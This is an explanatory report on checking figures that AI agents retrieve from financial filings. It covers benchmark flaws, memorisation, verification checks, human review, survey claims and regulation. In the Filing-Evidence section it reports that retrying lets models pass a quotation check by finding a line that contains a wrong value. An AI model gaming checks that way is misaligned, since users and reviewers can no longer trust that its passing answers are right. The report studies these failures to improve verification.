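A few errors in the answer key matter most when scores are high and close together. Five wrong entries in a key of 500 would limit a perfect agent to 99%. In FinRetrieval, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both using reasoning and the database, were one question apart, so a single disputed answer could have changed the leader.

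Benchmark makers can catch many faults before they publish. For BIGFINANCEBENCH, a second expert recalculated every answer and checked the marking criteria. The review logs contain substantive comments or edits for 81% of the questions, but this is not an error rate, because many of them concerned wording or the allocation of points.

A correct answer key can also become outdated, because the right answer to a question about the "current year" changes. To prevent this, Vals AI replaced many such phrases with fixed dates early in 2026.

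A score that stops rising can also be a sign of faults in the test. Vals AI stopped adding new models to *CorpFin*, its test on long credit agreements, because performance had levelled off, with a best score of only 73.19%. The score alone doesn't show whether the remaining questions are too hard for the models or some of the expected answers are open to dispute.

### Memorised answers

When a model answers with a figure from its training data instead of looking it up, it inflates a score that is supposed to measure retrieval. Answering from training data does no harm when the user wants an old figure and the figure is correct, but it won't help with a report published last week.

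Some benchmark makers keep most questions private to stop models from learning the answers. Vals AI bases its version 2 results on 450 private questions, and Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues released only 50 of their 928. The 150 FinanceBench questions and all 500 FinRetrieval questions are public, as are their answers. Newer models may have been trained on them, so a near-perfect score on either test may partly reflect memorised answers. Even when the questions are private, a model may have been trained on the filings they draw on.

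Records of tool calls help identify answers given without a lookup. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B called no tools in 83% of its attempts, yet 20.8% of its final answers were right. Even if it was right in all of the remaining 17%, some of its correct answers must have come without a lookup. It may have remembered the figures or used figures given in the question.

Another check is to run the same questions with search switched off, as Hu and colleagues did for FinSearchComp. Questions about figures published after the model was trained are a stronger test, because it cannot have memorised the answers.

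### Who makes the tests

Many financial benchmarks, including Daloopa's, come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Samaya AI (2026) announced in July that its system had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierFinance, a benchmark Samaya created. A company can design such a test honestly and still favour its own product, because it naturally writes questions about the problems it has worked on most.

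Rogo left its own agent out of the published ranking of ten models and used only questions that its agent had failed. But question writers could choose which other leading systems to test. If they tested one more often than the rest, the final set would contain more questions that this system got wrong. Two of the researchers have since moved to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 had the best final-answer score.

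*Fin-RATE* received funding from Goldman Sachs, where two of its authors work. A bank is more likely to buy such systems than to sell them, so it has less reason to want a particular model to win. Vals AI does not enter a model of its own, but it offers licences for 450 practice questions. A developer that pays for them can prepare for the kinds of questions in the private test, though not the exact questions.

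Outsiders can check a test for bias more easily when its makers publish the questions and answers. FinRetrieval's are public, so a competitor such as Primer could dispute individual entries. Private tests protect better against memorisation, but outsiders cannot check their answer keys this way.

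## Checking an answer before it is used

A program can check an agent's answer against other information, such as the page it came from, the other rows of the accounts or last year's figure. A check exposes an error only if the answer is inconsistent with that information, so a wrong answer can pass several checks.

### A quotation with its page

One simple check requires the agent to name the page and copy the line that contains the figure. Software then searches that page for the line. An invented figure usually fails, because no line contains it.

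Nandula built a benchmark, Filing-Evidence, to measure how well this works. It has 1,000 questions about 90 recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs from 45 large US companies. Each question came with three pages in random order. For 875 questions, these were the page with the answer, a page next to it and one chosen at random. For the other 125, none of the pages contained the figure, and the right reply was "not found". The ten models tested were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

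The checker accepted an answer if it had the required format, cited a page the model had received, quoted that page word for word, and gave a value that appeared in the quotation. The checker did not have access to the answer key. Nandula calls an answer "confident-wrong" if it passes every check but its value is wrong.

The models answered in up to three setups. In the plain setup, they answered each question once. In the retry setup, a model whose answer failed a check was told which check and tried again. In the third setup, the five models with a separate reasoning mode used that mode. The table shows the share of the 875 answerable questions that each model got right with valid evidence, and the number of confident-wrong answers.

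| Model | Plain, right | Plain, confident-wrong | Retry, right | Retry, confident-wrong | Reasoning, right | Reasoning, confident-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 36 | 84.5% | 36 | 74.6% | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 112 | 77.4% | 118 | 80.7% | 56 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% | 64 | 76.2% | 72 | 81.3% | 38 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% | 110 | 73.0% | 111 | 82.3% | 61 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 66.7% | 77 | 69.6% | 86 | – | – |
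| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4% | 117 | 64.3% | 134 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 102 | 62.7% | 124 | – | – |
| Phi-4 | 57.3% | 151 | 60.8% | 167 | – | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% | 105 | 42.4% | 105 | 54.4% | 72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1% | 70 | 17.3% | 70 | – | – |

In the plain setup, the ten models together gave 5,293 right answers and 944 confident but wrong ones, so about 15% of the answers that passed the checks on answerable questions were wrong. Of the 944 wrong answers, 57% had scale or unit errors, 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were for a different item.

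Qwen3.5-9B's mistake about Bank of America, described earlier, passed all four checks. The page and the quoted row were genuine, and the row contained both the model's figure, 2,874, and the right one, 3,145.

The check also let through 73 figures that models gave when the right reply was "not found". A real line with a number in it passes even if it is unrelated to the question. Nandula asked for the complete line but accepted any part of it, so a stricter program could at least require the row's name.

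Larger models probably misread scales and columns less often than these ten. But when they do, the quotation will be just as genuine.

### Trying again after a failed check

Retrying raised accuracy by between 0.1 and 3.9 points. It could not reduce the number of confident-wrong answers, because only answers that failed a check got a second attempt, and confident-wrong answers had already passed. For four models, retrying increased that number by more than chance would explain.

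The figures for Phi-4 below cover answerable questions and are calculated from the paper's percentages and counts.

| Phi-4 | Before retrying | After retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | about 501 | about 532 |
| Confident-wrong answers | 151 | 167 |
| Share of these passing answers that were right | about 77% | about 76% |

Retrying gave Phi-4 31 more right answers and 16 more confident-wrong ones, so about a third of its newly accepted answers were wrong. Across the ten models, retrying added 204 right answers and 79 confident-wrong ones, so 28% of the newly accepted answers were wrong, compared with 15% of those that passed at the first attempt. Nandula explains that a model can make a wrong value pass by finding a line that contains it. A system that retries should therefore record which answers needed a second attempt, so that a person can check those first.

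Reasoning worked better. It reduced the number of confident wrong answers from all five models that supported it, from 427 to 243 in total, though the drop for Nemotron could be chance. Accuracy rose for four of the five. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell, largely because it hit the output length limit on 180 questions and gave no usable answer to 88 of them. Reasoning also made the models write 8 to 67 times as much text per answer.

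### Column headings, units and identifiers

Nandula suggests a stronger checker could require the model to also quote the column heading and the statement of units, and then test whether they belong to the figure. Such a checker would target the two kinds of error that made up 87% of the confident-wrong answers, but nobody has yet reported results for one on Filing-Evidence.

The unit is easier to check, because software can search upwards from the quoted row for the nearest statement of units and compare it with the scale in the answer. In the Gujarat accounts that Tamang and colleagues examined, 90% of figures had such a statement within 26 lines. An exception such as "except per share data" would still need its own rule.

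Columns are harder to check, because the software has to match each number to its heading. In the Bank of America case, a model could correctly quote the heading for the nine months to September 2025 and still copy the wrong figure, −2,874. To catch this, the checker needs either the table's structure or the XBRL tags. The tags attach dates to each figure and also prevent most scale errors.

Software can check whether the company identifier in the source, such as an SEC number or a bank's LEI, matches the company in the question. This catches figures taken from another company's filing and takes very little computation. It fails if the agent chose the wrong identifier at the start, because the source will then match that wrong identifier. A separate program should therefore look up the company from the user's own words, and the answer should include the full legal name so that the user can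 spot a mistake. When a utility's 10-K covers several companies, the check has to use the entity label on the figure, because the filing as a whole matches all of them.

### When the balance sheet still balances

Total assets always equal total liabilities plus equity, the owners' share. A program can fetch all three figures and test whether they add up. The invented company below shows which errors this check catches.

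| What the agent read | Assets | Liabilities | Equity | Balances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right figures | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million | Yes |
| All three in thousands instead of millions | $500 thousand | $300 thousand | $200 thousand | Yes |
| All three from the previous year | $450 million | $280 million | $170 million | Yes |
| All three from a subsidiary | $320 million | $230 million | $90 million | Yes |
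| Only assets from the previous year | $450 million | $300 million | $200 million | No |

Checking that total assets equal liabilities plus equity can reveal that the agent has misread one of the three figures, for example by taking total current assets for total assets. The check misses a scale error that multiplies all three figures by the same factor, because the two sides remain equal. It also misses the error when all three figures come from the balance sheet of the wrong year or company, because every balance sheet balances.

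Some companies do not state their total liabilities, and an agent may fill the gap by subtracting equity from assets. Checking that assets equal liabilities plus equity is then useless, because the equation holds automatically. The check can also fail on correct figures if a company has mezzanine equity, which consists of items such as redeemable preferred shares that sit between debt and equity. The extraction system in the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) adds mezzanine equity as a separate term and also tests whether subtotals match their component rows.

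Checking totals can locate errors even without an answer key. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn the budget of the Indian state of Karnataka into tables. They ran 2,311 checks, of which 1,952 (84%) passed. The pass rate was about 80% when they compared the sum of the rows with the printed total, and about 96% when they compared the same total from two parts of the budget.

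These pass rates don't measure accuracy, because a single misread row can make a whole sum fail. A failed check helps locate the error. One report, for example, identified a total on page 3 where two of the four columns did not match. A pass is less informative, since a wrong unit throughout the table would leave every sum intact.

*AUDITFLOW* (2026) applies similar rules to XBRL filings. It checks whether figures have the correct sign and whether totals equal the sum of their parts.

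### How well programs and models find planted errors

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, tested such rules by planting errors in the accounts of 43 large US companies. Each altered set of accounts had one figure changed by a known percentage, mostly between 0.5% and 20%. A program with 15 accounting rules found 52.8% of 1,942 planted errors and raised no false alarms on the 43 unaltered sets. (Panda had chosen rules that the unaltered accounts satisfied.)

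The program found every error that broke a link between two statements, such as the match between net income on the income statement and on the cash flow statement. It found 31% of those that broke a sum within a statement and 14% of those that affected comparisons between years. When the program allowed almost no tolerance, the size of the change made little difference, because detection depended on whether a rule covered the altered figure. With a tolerance of 5%, the program found 21.5% of the errors. Panda also tried 30 rules, which found every error but also flagged every unaltered set.

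Language models had the opposite problem of flagging accounts that were correct. Panda tested 14 models on 105 sets of accounts, 62 with an error and 43 without, and gave them a list of relationships to check. Nine of the models flagged at least 41 of the 43 correct sets, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which flagged all 43. Flagging everything catches every error but doesn't help the user decide what to trust.

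The arithmetic behind these false alarms was usually right. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The two figures differed because the simplified accounts in the test left out Cisco's other current assets. The list of relationships in the instructions may have encouraged this mistake, so different instructions might lower the false-alarm rates.

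Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors without a false alarm, but some were easy to spot. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out among whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered figures, Claude found 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 mostly Chinese documents, such as research reports and contracts. Their benchmark, FinED-Bench, leaves out balance sheets and income statements. It scores reviewers by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were right.

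GPT-4o had the highest F1 score of the models on the main test, at 48.3%, while two finance students scored 63.6% on a sample of 100 documents. GPT-4o found 67% of the errors, but 38% of its objections were right. The students found 44% to 61% of the errors, depending on the type of error, and about 84% of their objections were right. On a small English set of 56 documents, GPT-5 scored 53.4%. All of these models have much stronger successors.

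GPT-4o's F1 was 81.1% on wrong units but only 9.2% on calculation errors and 16.4% on figures that conflicted with another part of the document. The units score is weak evidence of how well it would check financial tables, because the unit errors were often absurd in context, such as a construction project planned to last 180 hours instead of 180 days. A balance sheet labelled in thousands instead of millions is not obviously wrong in this way. GPT-4o also generated the errors and helped to filter them, which may have raised its scores.

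The best F1 score was close to 60% on short research reports but below 17% on long company bylaws and prospectuses. A reviewing model should therefore do better when given the relevant page and its headings than when given a whole filing.

### Last year's figure and a second source

Comparing a figure with the previous year's exposes most scale errors, because few companies grow or shrink a thousandfold in a year. The earlier figure has to come from a different source, because if the agent takes both from the same misread table, the change between them looks normal.

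Comparing a figure with the previous period's often misses small errors and can flag correct answers. Starbucks' total assets rose by 53% in fiscal 2020, so a rule that flags changes of more than 50% would have flagged the correct figure. A bank's margin may change by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so a figure from the wrong quarter or based on the wrong definition could pass. An unchanged figure can also signal an error, such as an agent returning the 2019 total for 2020, because a large company's total rarely stays exactly the same.

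A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Two websites that buy data from the same vendor will repeat the vendor's mistakes. The agent should check a figure from a database against the filing.

Two good sources can still differ slightly, as Smith & Wesson's earnings release and 10-K did. A wide tolerance would avoid flagging such differences, but it could also let through a figure for the wrong entity. It is safer to allow only for rounding and have someone explain any larger difference.

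### Asking a second model

Another common check is to ask the same model or a different one the question again, and accept the answer if the two responses agree. Agreement between answers from the same model is weak evidence that they are correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers to each question in a set of difficult science and mathematics problems. In one comparison, 48% of the highly consistent results on the science questions were wrong.

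Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A financial lookup has far more possible wrong answers, but only a few are plausible, such as the number in the next column.

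The clearest evidence from company filings is in Gun's (2026) *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*. Four open models read selected passages from 15,600 10-Ks and reported whether each filing stated a numerical loan covenant (a limit that a lender sets, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings). Two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then read 420 of the filings in full, and Gun settled the cases where they disagreed.

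| Answers of the four models | Filings read in full | Filings with a covenant limit |
|---|---|---|
| All yes | 140 | 138 |
| Mixed | 60 | 48 |
| All no | 220 | 16 |

When all four models answered "yes", they were almost always right, but their unanimous "no" answers were less reliable. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, Gun estimates that about 5% of the unanimous "no" answers were wrong, or about 1% under a narrower definition of a covenant. All four models missed the limit in about one in eight of the filings that stated one.

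All 16 shared misses in the sample came from rules that applied to every model. In five cases, the selected passages did not include the relevant clause. In eight, the instructions did not ask for that kind of clause. In two, the limit was a formula that the software could not read as a number. In the last case, all four models extracted the limit correctly, but the sentence ran across a page break, so their quotations did not match the page exactly and the quotation check rejected them.

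A second agent that checks an answer needs a different source as well as a different model. Two agents that both query Daloopa's database for "2023FY" will agree on the wrong year's revenue. If the second agent works from the filing instead, it may notice the error. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) recommends using agreement to screen answers but not to validate them.

A second model can also judge an answer against the evidence. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara, 2026) describes a system with such a judge, tested on the 150 public FinanceBench questions. If the judge gave an answer a low score, the system retrieved more text and tried again with more careful instructions. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 53% to 86%, but the judge had access to the answer key for that result.

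Without the answer key, the judge sent back 33 of the 150 answers. By the judge's own scoring, the second round fixed 12 of them and left 21 wrong. If 53% of the system's first answers were right, about 70 were wrong, so the judge must have let at least 37 wrong answers through. The paper also says that the judge accepted only 31% of answers without the key, which seems inconsistent with the 117 it did not send back.

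Retrying did not improve the exact accuracy of numbers. It mostly repaired incomplete answers, such as one that gave Apple's 2023 revenue but not the requested comparison with 2022. The judge's separate test for numbers may have done slight harm, because it treated "$394.3 billion" and "$394,300 million" as different amounts. The system ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, and a current one would probably judge better.

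### Which check catches which error

The ratings below are judgements based on how each check works and the results above. "Isolated" means the error affects only one of the three figures in the balance-sheet equation.

| Error | Quoted row | Quoted headings and unit | Company identifier | Balance-sheet equation | Last year's figure | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | Usually | Usually | No | If isolated | Sometimes | Usually |
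| Wrong company | No | Sometimes | Usually | If isolated | Sometimes | Usually |
| Wrong period or column | No | Usually | No | If isolated | Rarely | Usually |
| Wrong scale | No | Usually | No | If isolated | Usually | Usually |
| Wrong line or definition | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | If isolated | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Wrong sign | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | If isolated | Sometimes | Sometimes |
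| Superseded version | No | No | No | No | No | Sometimes |

The balance-sheet equation also cannot check figures that are not part of it, such as net interest margin. A wrong definition is hard to catch with any of these checks, because the figure, its headings and its source can all be genuine.

The best combination of checks depends on the errors an agent makes. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking financial agents, sorts 190 errors into five groups. In 76% of them, the value was missing from the cited source or did not match it, and 17% came from a wrong definition, formula or interpretation. Wrong periods, mismatched figures and faulty arithmetic together made up 7%. In FinRetrieval, by contrast, wrong periods alone caused 43% of agents' errors. A firm that copied its checks from one of these studies could miss most of the errors in its own system.

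### What a human reviewer adds

A person checking an answer can notice an ambiguous question or a figure that makes no sense for the business, but may also approve whatever the agent provides. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too heavily on automated advice and four in which they did not. The evidence of over-reliance was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check carefully.

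*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory review can use up scarce time, become a formality or make a reviewer more attached to a mistaken first view. One remedy is for the reviewer to find the figure in the filing before seeing the agent's answer. A faster method is to show the reviewer the row with its column heading, unit and company name, so that they do not just search for the number.

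Reviewers can also concentrate on doubtful cases. *FinReporting* (2026) describes a system that sends a figure to a person when a rule-based program and a model give different answers, or when the evidence is weak. Gun's results suggest that this is sensible but can miss errors that the program and the model share.

Whether to check everything depends on how much time an error would waste. In an experiment with an AI reviewer, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) assumed that checking one line takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking all nine lines of a draft took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. Under the same assumptions, checking a single figure saves time once its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.5%. Even the best agent in FinRetrieval was wrong on 9.2% of questions, so a person should check every figure where an error would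 waste 10 hours. In a rough internal note, an error may waste only a few minutes, and a full check would take more time than it saves.

### Checking a random sample

When there are too many answers to check, people can check a random sample to estimate the error rate of the rest. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^300. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so a higher error rate would probably have produced at least one error in the sample. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

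| Answers checked, no errors found | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The reviewer would then need about 475 checks in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 1%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer notices only half of them, a clean sample of 300 shows that the error rate is probably below 2%. The students in He and colleagues' test missed around half of the planted errors, although those documents were much longer than a single row and its headings.

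An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. If only 20 of the 300 answers concern companies with a March year-end, and none of those 20 contains an error, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 14%. A reviewer who suspects trouble with fiscal years, or with accounts in lakh and crore, should draw a separate sample for each.

An error rate estimated from a sample does not show which of the remaining figures are wrong. Even at a rate of 1%, a table of 10,000 figures would contain about 100 errors. The estimate also applies only to the system that produced the answers, so a new model or a change in the database's labels requires a new sample.

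## Wrong figures in use and who answers for them

A valuation model can require looking up dozens of figures, so even a low error rate per lookup can leave most models with at least one wrong figure. The best agent in FinRetrieval answered 90.8% of questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get ten lookups all right about 38% of the time (0.908^10).

| Accuracy per lookup | All of 10 right | All of 50 right | All of 100 right |
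|---|---|---|---|
| 90.8% | 38% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

To have a 95% chance of getting all ten right, an agent would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each.

The chance of all ten answers being right also varies with the companies' financial year-end. The same agent scored about 95.7% on companies with December year-ends, which gives a 64% chance. It scored 64.7% on companies with March year-ends, which gives a chance of about 1%, although that score comes from only 17 questions.

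### Why errors come in groups

Errors are not independent in practice. An agent that misunderstands a company's fiscal year will probably retrieve every figure for that company from the wrong year. Suppose a table has ten figures for each of ten companies, and 9.2% of figures are wrong on average. The table below compares independent errors with the opposite extreme, where a company's figures are either all right or all wrong.

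| | Independent errors | Whole companies wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures, on average | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Companies with at least one error, on average | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| Chance that all 100 figures are right | Under 0.01% | 38% |

Real tables probably fall somewhere in between. FinRetrieval can't show where, because Kim and Huang chose a company separately for each question and most companies probably appear only once.

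Grouped errors can be harder to notice. Suppose a company's revenue grew by 10% in fiscal 2022, 20% in 2023 and 5% in 2024. An agent that always used the following year's figure would report growth of 20% for 2022 and 5% for 2023. These figures are consistent with one another, and the mistake matters only when someone compares them with another company's. But grouped errors take less work to check for, since checking the dates on one figure per company would expose most of them.

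### What the 2026 surveys counted

Three surveys from 2026 asked about the effects of AI errors at work. Workiva and Macabacus sponsored two of them and announced them in *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) and *62% of financial services professionals* (2026), respectively. City AM's *Businesses are suffering financial losses from faulty AI advice* reports the third, by the accounting software company Dext.

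| Sponsor | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workiva | 847 senior executives | Internal audits had found AI errors that reached external audiences or the board | 26% |
| Macabacus | Users of its software, number not given | Respondent believed an AI error had reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past year | 62% |
| Dext | UK accountants and bookkeepers | Businesses had lost money through mistakes caused by AI | 50% |

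All three surveys cover AI output in general, including text, slides and tax advice, so none gives an error rate for lookups. Their sponsors sell software for reporting, checking or bookkeeping, and benefit if customers worry about errors.

Workiva's announcement doesn't define an error, so a wrong total and a badly worded sentence could both count. The 26% is a share of executives, not of documents. It may be too low, because an executive whose company doesn't audit its use of AI has no audit findings to report. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* adds that 45% of executives were very confident, and 39% somewhat confident, in AI output used in an annual report without human review, and calls this "likely a false confidence". The survey doesn't establish that their confidence is false, since a company can find one error in a year of mostly accurate work.

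According to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, 47% of the investors in Workiva's survey look for AI errors in company disclosures.

In the news report *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, Lagonsin (2026) reversed Workiva's main finding by writing that audits had caught the errors before they reached outsiders or the board. The report's 26% figure matched Workiva's announcement, so checking only that number would not have revealed the mistake.

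The Macabacus result depends even more on wording. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 46% answered "probably, but no one noticed", and describes them as part of the 62%. If the 46% is a share of all respondents, only 16% of respondents were surer than "probably". If it is a share of the 62%, about a third of all respondents were. The headline also presents individuals' beliefs as a fact about firms, and leaves out that some of the errors may have reached only internal decision-makers.

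### Wrong figures in public

The clearest public case dates from February 2023, when the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi demonstrated the new Bing chatbot by asking it for the main points of a quarterly earnings release from the clothing company Gap. South Western Times' *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo* lists several mistakes in its answer, including an operating margin that does not appear in the release.

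Bing then compared Gap with Lululemon, another clothing company. Dmitri Brereton checked the comparison against the companies' accounts in an analysis that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

| Figure | Bing's answer | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gap operating margin | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Lululemon gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon operating margin | 20.7% | 19% |
| Lululemon diluted earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

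Bing gave the right cash and inventory figures for Lululemon but the wrong ones for Gap. Brereton notes that Microsoft had recorded the demonstration in advance, so it had time to check the figures. The errors made the news about a week later in Fortune's *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023).

Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen AI summaries of its articles by late March 2025, according to a New York Times report cited in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One summary gave the wrong timing for a tariff announcement, although the article below it was correct.

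There seems to be no well-documented public case of an investor trading on a wrong figure that an AI agent retrieved, or of a company putting one in a filing. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because firms have little reason to publicise such mistakes, and a wrong number in a spreadsheet looks the same whether an agent or a person entered it.

### When a summary changes the conclusion

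Some systems pass one model's summary to a second model, which draws the conclusion. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how often relying on a summary changes the conclusion. They used 300 management discussions, the sections of quarterly reports (10-Qs) where managers explain the results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls. All came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies.

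GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points. A second model read either the summary or the full text and estimated the probability that the shares' return over the next quarter would be "bear" (a loss of more than 5%), "bull" (a gain of more than 5%) or "neutral" (anything in between). Lee and colleagues counted a flip when the most likely outcome differed between the summary and the full text. Because a model can also change its answer when it reads the same text twice, they measured how often that happened as a baseline.

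| Second model | Document | Flips on rereading the full text | Flips after a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10-Q discussion | 11.0% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Earnings call | 8.8% | 23.9% |
| Average of Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10-Q discussion | 7.0% | 31.5% |
| Average of Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Earnings call | 5.7% | 24.9% |

For Gemini, summarising the 10-Q discussions therefore added about 22 points to the flip rate.

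In *Flippin' heck*, the investment strategist Klement (2026) describes the outcomes in Lee and colleagues' study as buy, hold and sell recommendations, and the flips as changes from buy to sell or the reverse. But Lee and colleagues told the model not to make a full investment recommendation, and they also counted a change from neutral to bull as a flip.

The summaries often kept the main results but dropped the context needed to interpret them, such as a caveat or a comparison with the previous year. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the 10-Q discussions and 9% in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context to summaries that had changed the model's answer, the model returned to its original answer in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added other facts from the same filing.

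One summary of a Lockheed Martin call presented the Golden Dome missile-defence project as a main source of new growth but left out management's warning that the company could not yet put a number on the opportunity. Gemini classified the full call as neutral and the summary as bullish.

Asking for context in the instructions cut Gemini's flip rate on the 10-Q discussions from 33.0% to 21.3%. A more elaborate method, in which an agent checked two summaries against the source and chose one, lowered the rate to 20.3%, which is not a statistically significant improvement over the simpler fix.

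Lee and colleagues did not plant wrong figures, so the study doesn't measure the damage from a failed lookup. It also used two small models in place of analysts. A flipped conclusion is not necessarily a mistake, since the conclusion from the full text could be wrong. Still, the results suggest that an agent should pass on a figure's qualifiers as well as its value. If a second model receives only "net interest margin: 3.01%", nothing shows that the bank adjusted the figure for tax.

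### What regulators require

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, published its latest annual oversight report on December 9, 2025. The report has a separate section on generative AI and discusses the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise. Another law firm, Goodwin (2026), sees the report as a sign of what FINRA will focus on in its next round of examinations.

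The report is guidance. In January 2026 Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, followed it with a post on agents, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. The post creates no new requirements but reminds firms that existing rules apply whatever technology they use. A firm can therefore break a binding rule by sending out a wrong figure, even though no rule mentions AI agents.

| Text | Binding? | What it means for a firm that uses agents |
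|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Yes | The firm must supervise its business under written procedures |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Yes | Communications with the public must be fair and not misleading, and a qualified supervisor must approve most material for retail investors before use |
| 2026 oversight report | No | The firm should adapt its written procedures to the technology it uses |
| Post on AI agents | No | Existing rules still apply |

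The advice on written procedures comes from DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025). None of these texts requires a person to check every figure an agent retrieves. Under Rule 2210, for material sent only to institutional investors, a firm can train its staff and carry out follow-up checks instead of approving each item in advance.

In the UK, a Financial Conduct Authority rule requires firms' communications with clients to be fair, clear and not misleading. EU investment law sets the same standard, and neither makes an exception for figures found by software.

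At a listed company, the executives who certify the 10-K answer for a wrong figure in it, even if an agent supplied the number.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers also making businesses pay for the errors of their customer-service chatbots. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a fare. A client who relied on a wrong figure in a bank's report would have to bring a different kind of claim, but blaming the software would probably not help the bank much.

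### Should a person check every figure?

The main argument for checking every figure is that wrong figures often look right, so a firm cannot tell which ones it can safely leave unchecked. An analyst may also look up a figure for a rough note and later paste it into a client presentation. The people closest to the work may not be the best judges of it. Randall reports that in the Macabacus survey, 43% of analysts and associates said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of senior staff.

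The argument for matching review to risk is that reviewers' time is limited. Checking 500 figures at three minutes each takes 25 hours, and a firm can make better use of that time by checking the figures that would do the most harm if wrong. In the same survey, 85% of respondents already spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. When asked what would make them trust the output more, 27% chose mandatory human review, 27% a full record of what the AI had changed, and 25% automatic checks in their existing tools.

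Full review makes most sense for figures that a firm publishes, sends to clients or relies on for a large decision. These are usually a small share of the figures an agent retrieves. For working figures, automatic checks and a look at the dates for each company should be enough, provided the spreadsheet marks the figures as not fully reviewed. Anyone who later copies one into a client document will then know that it still needs full review.
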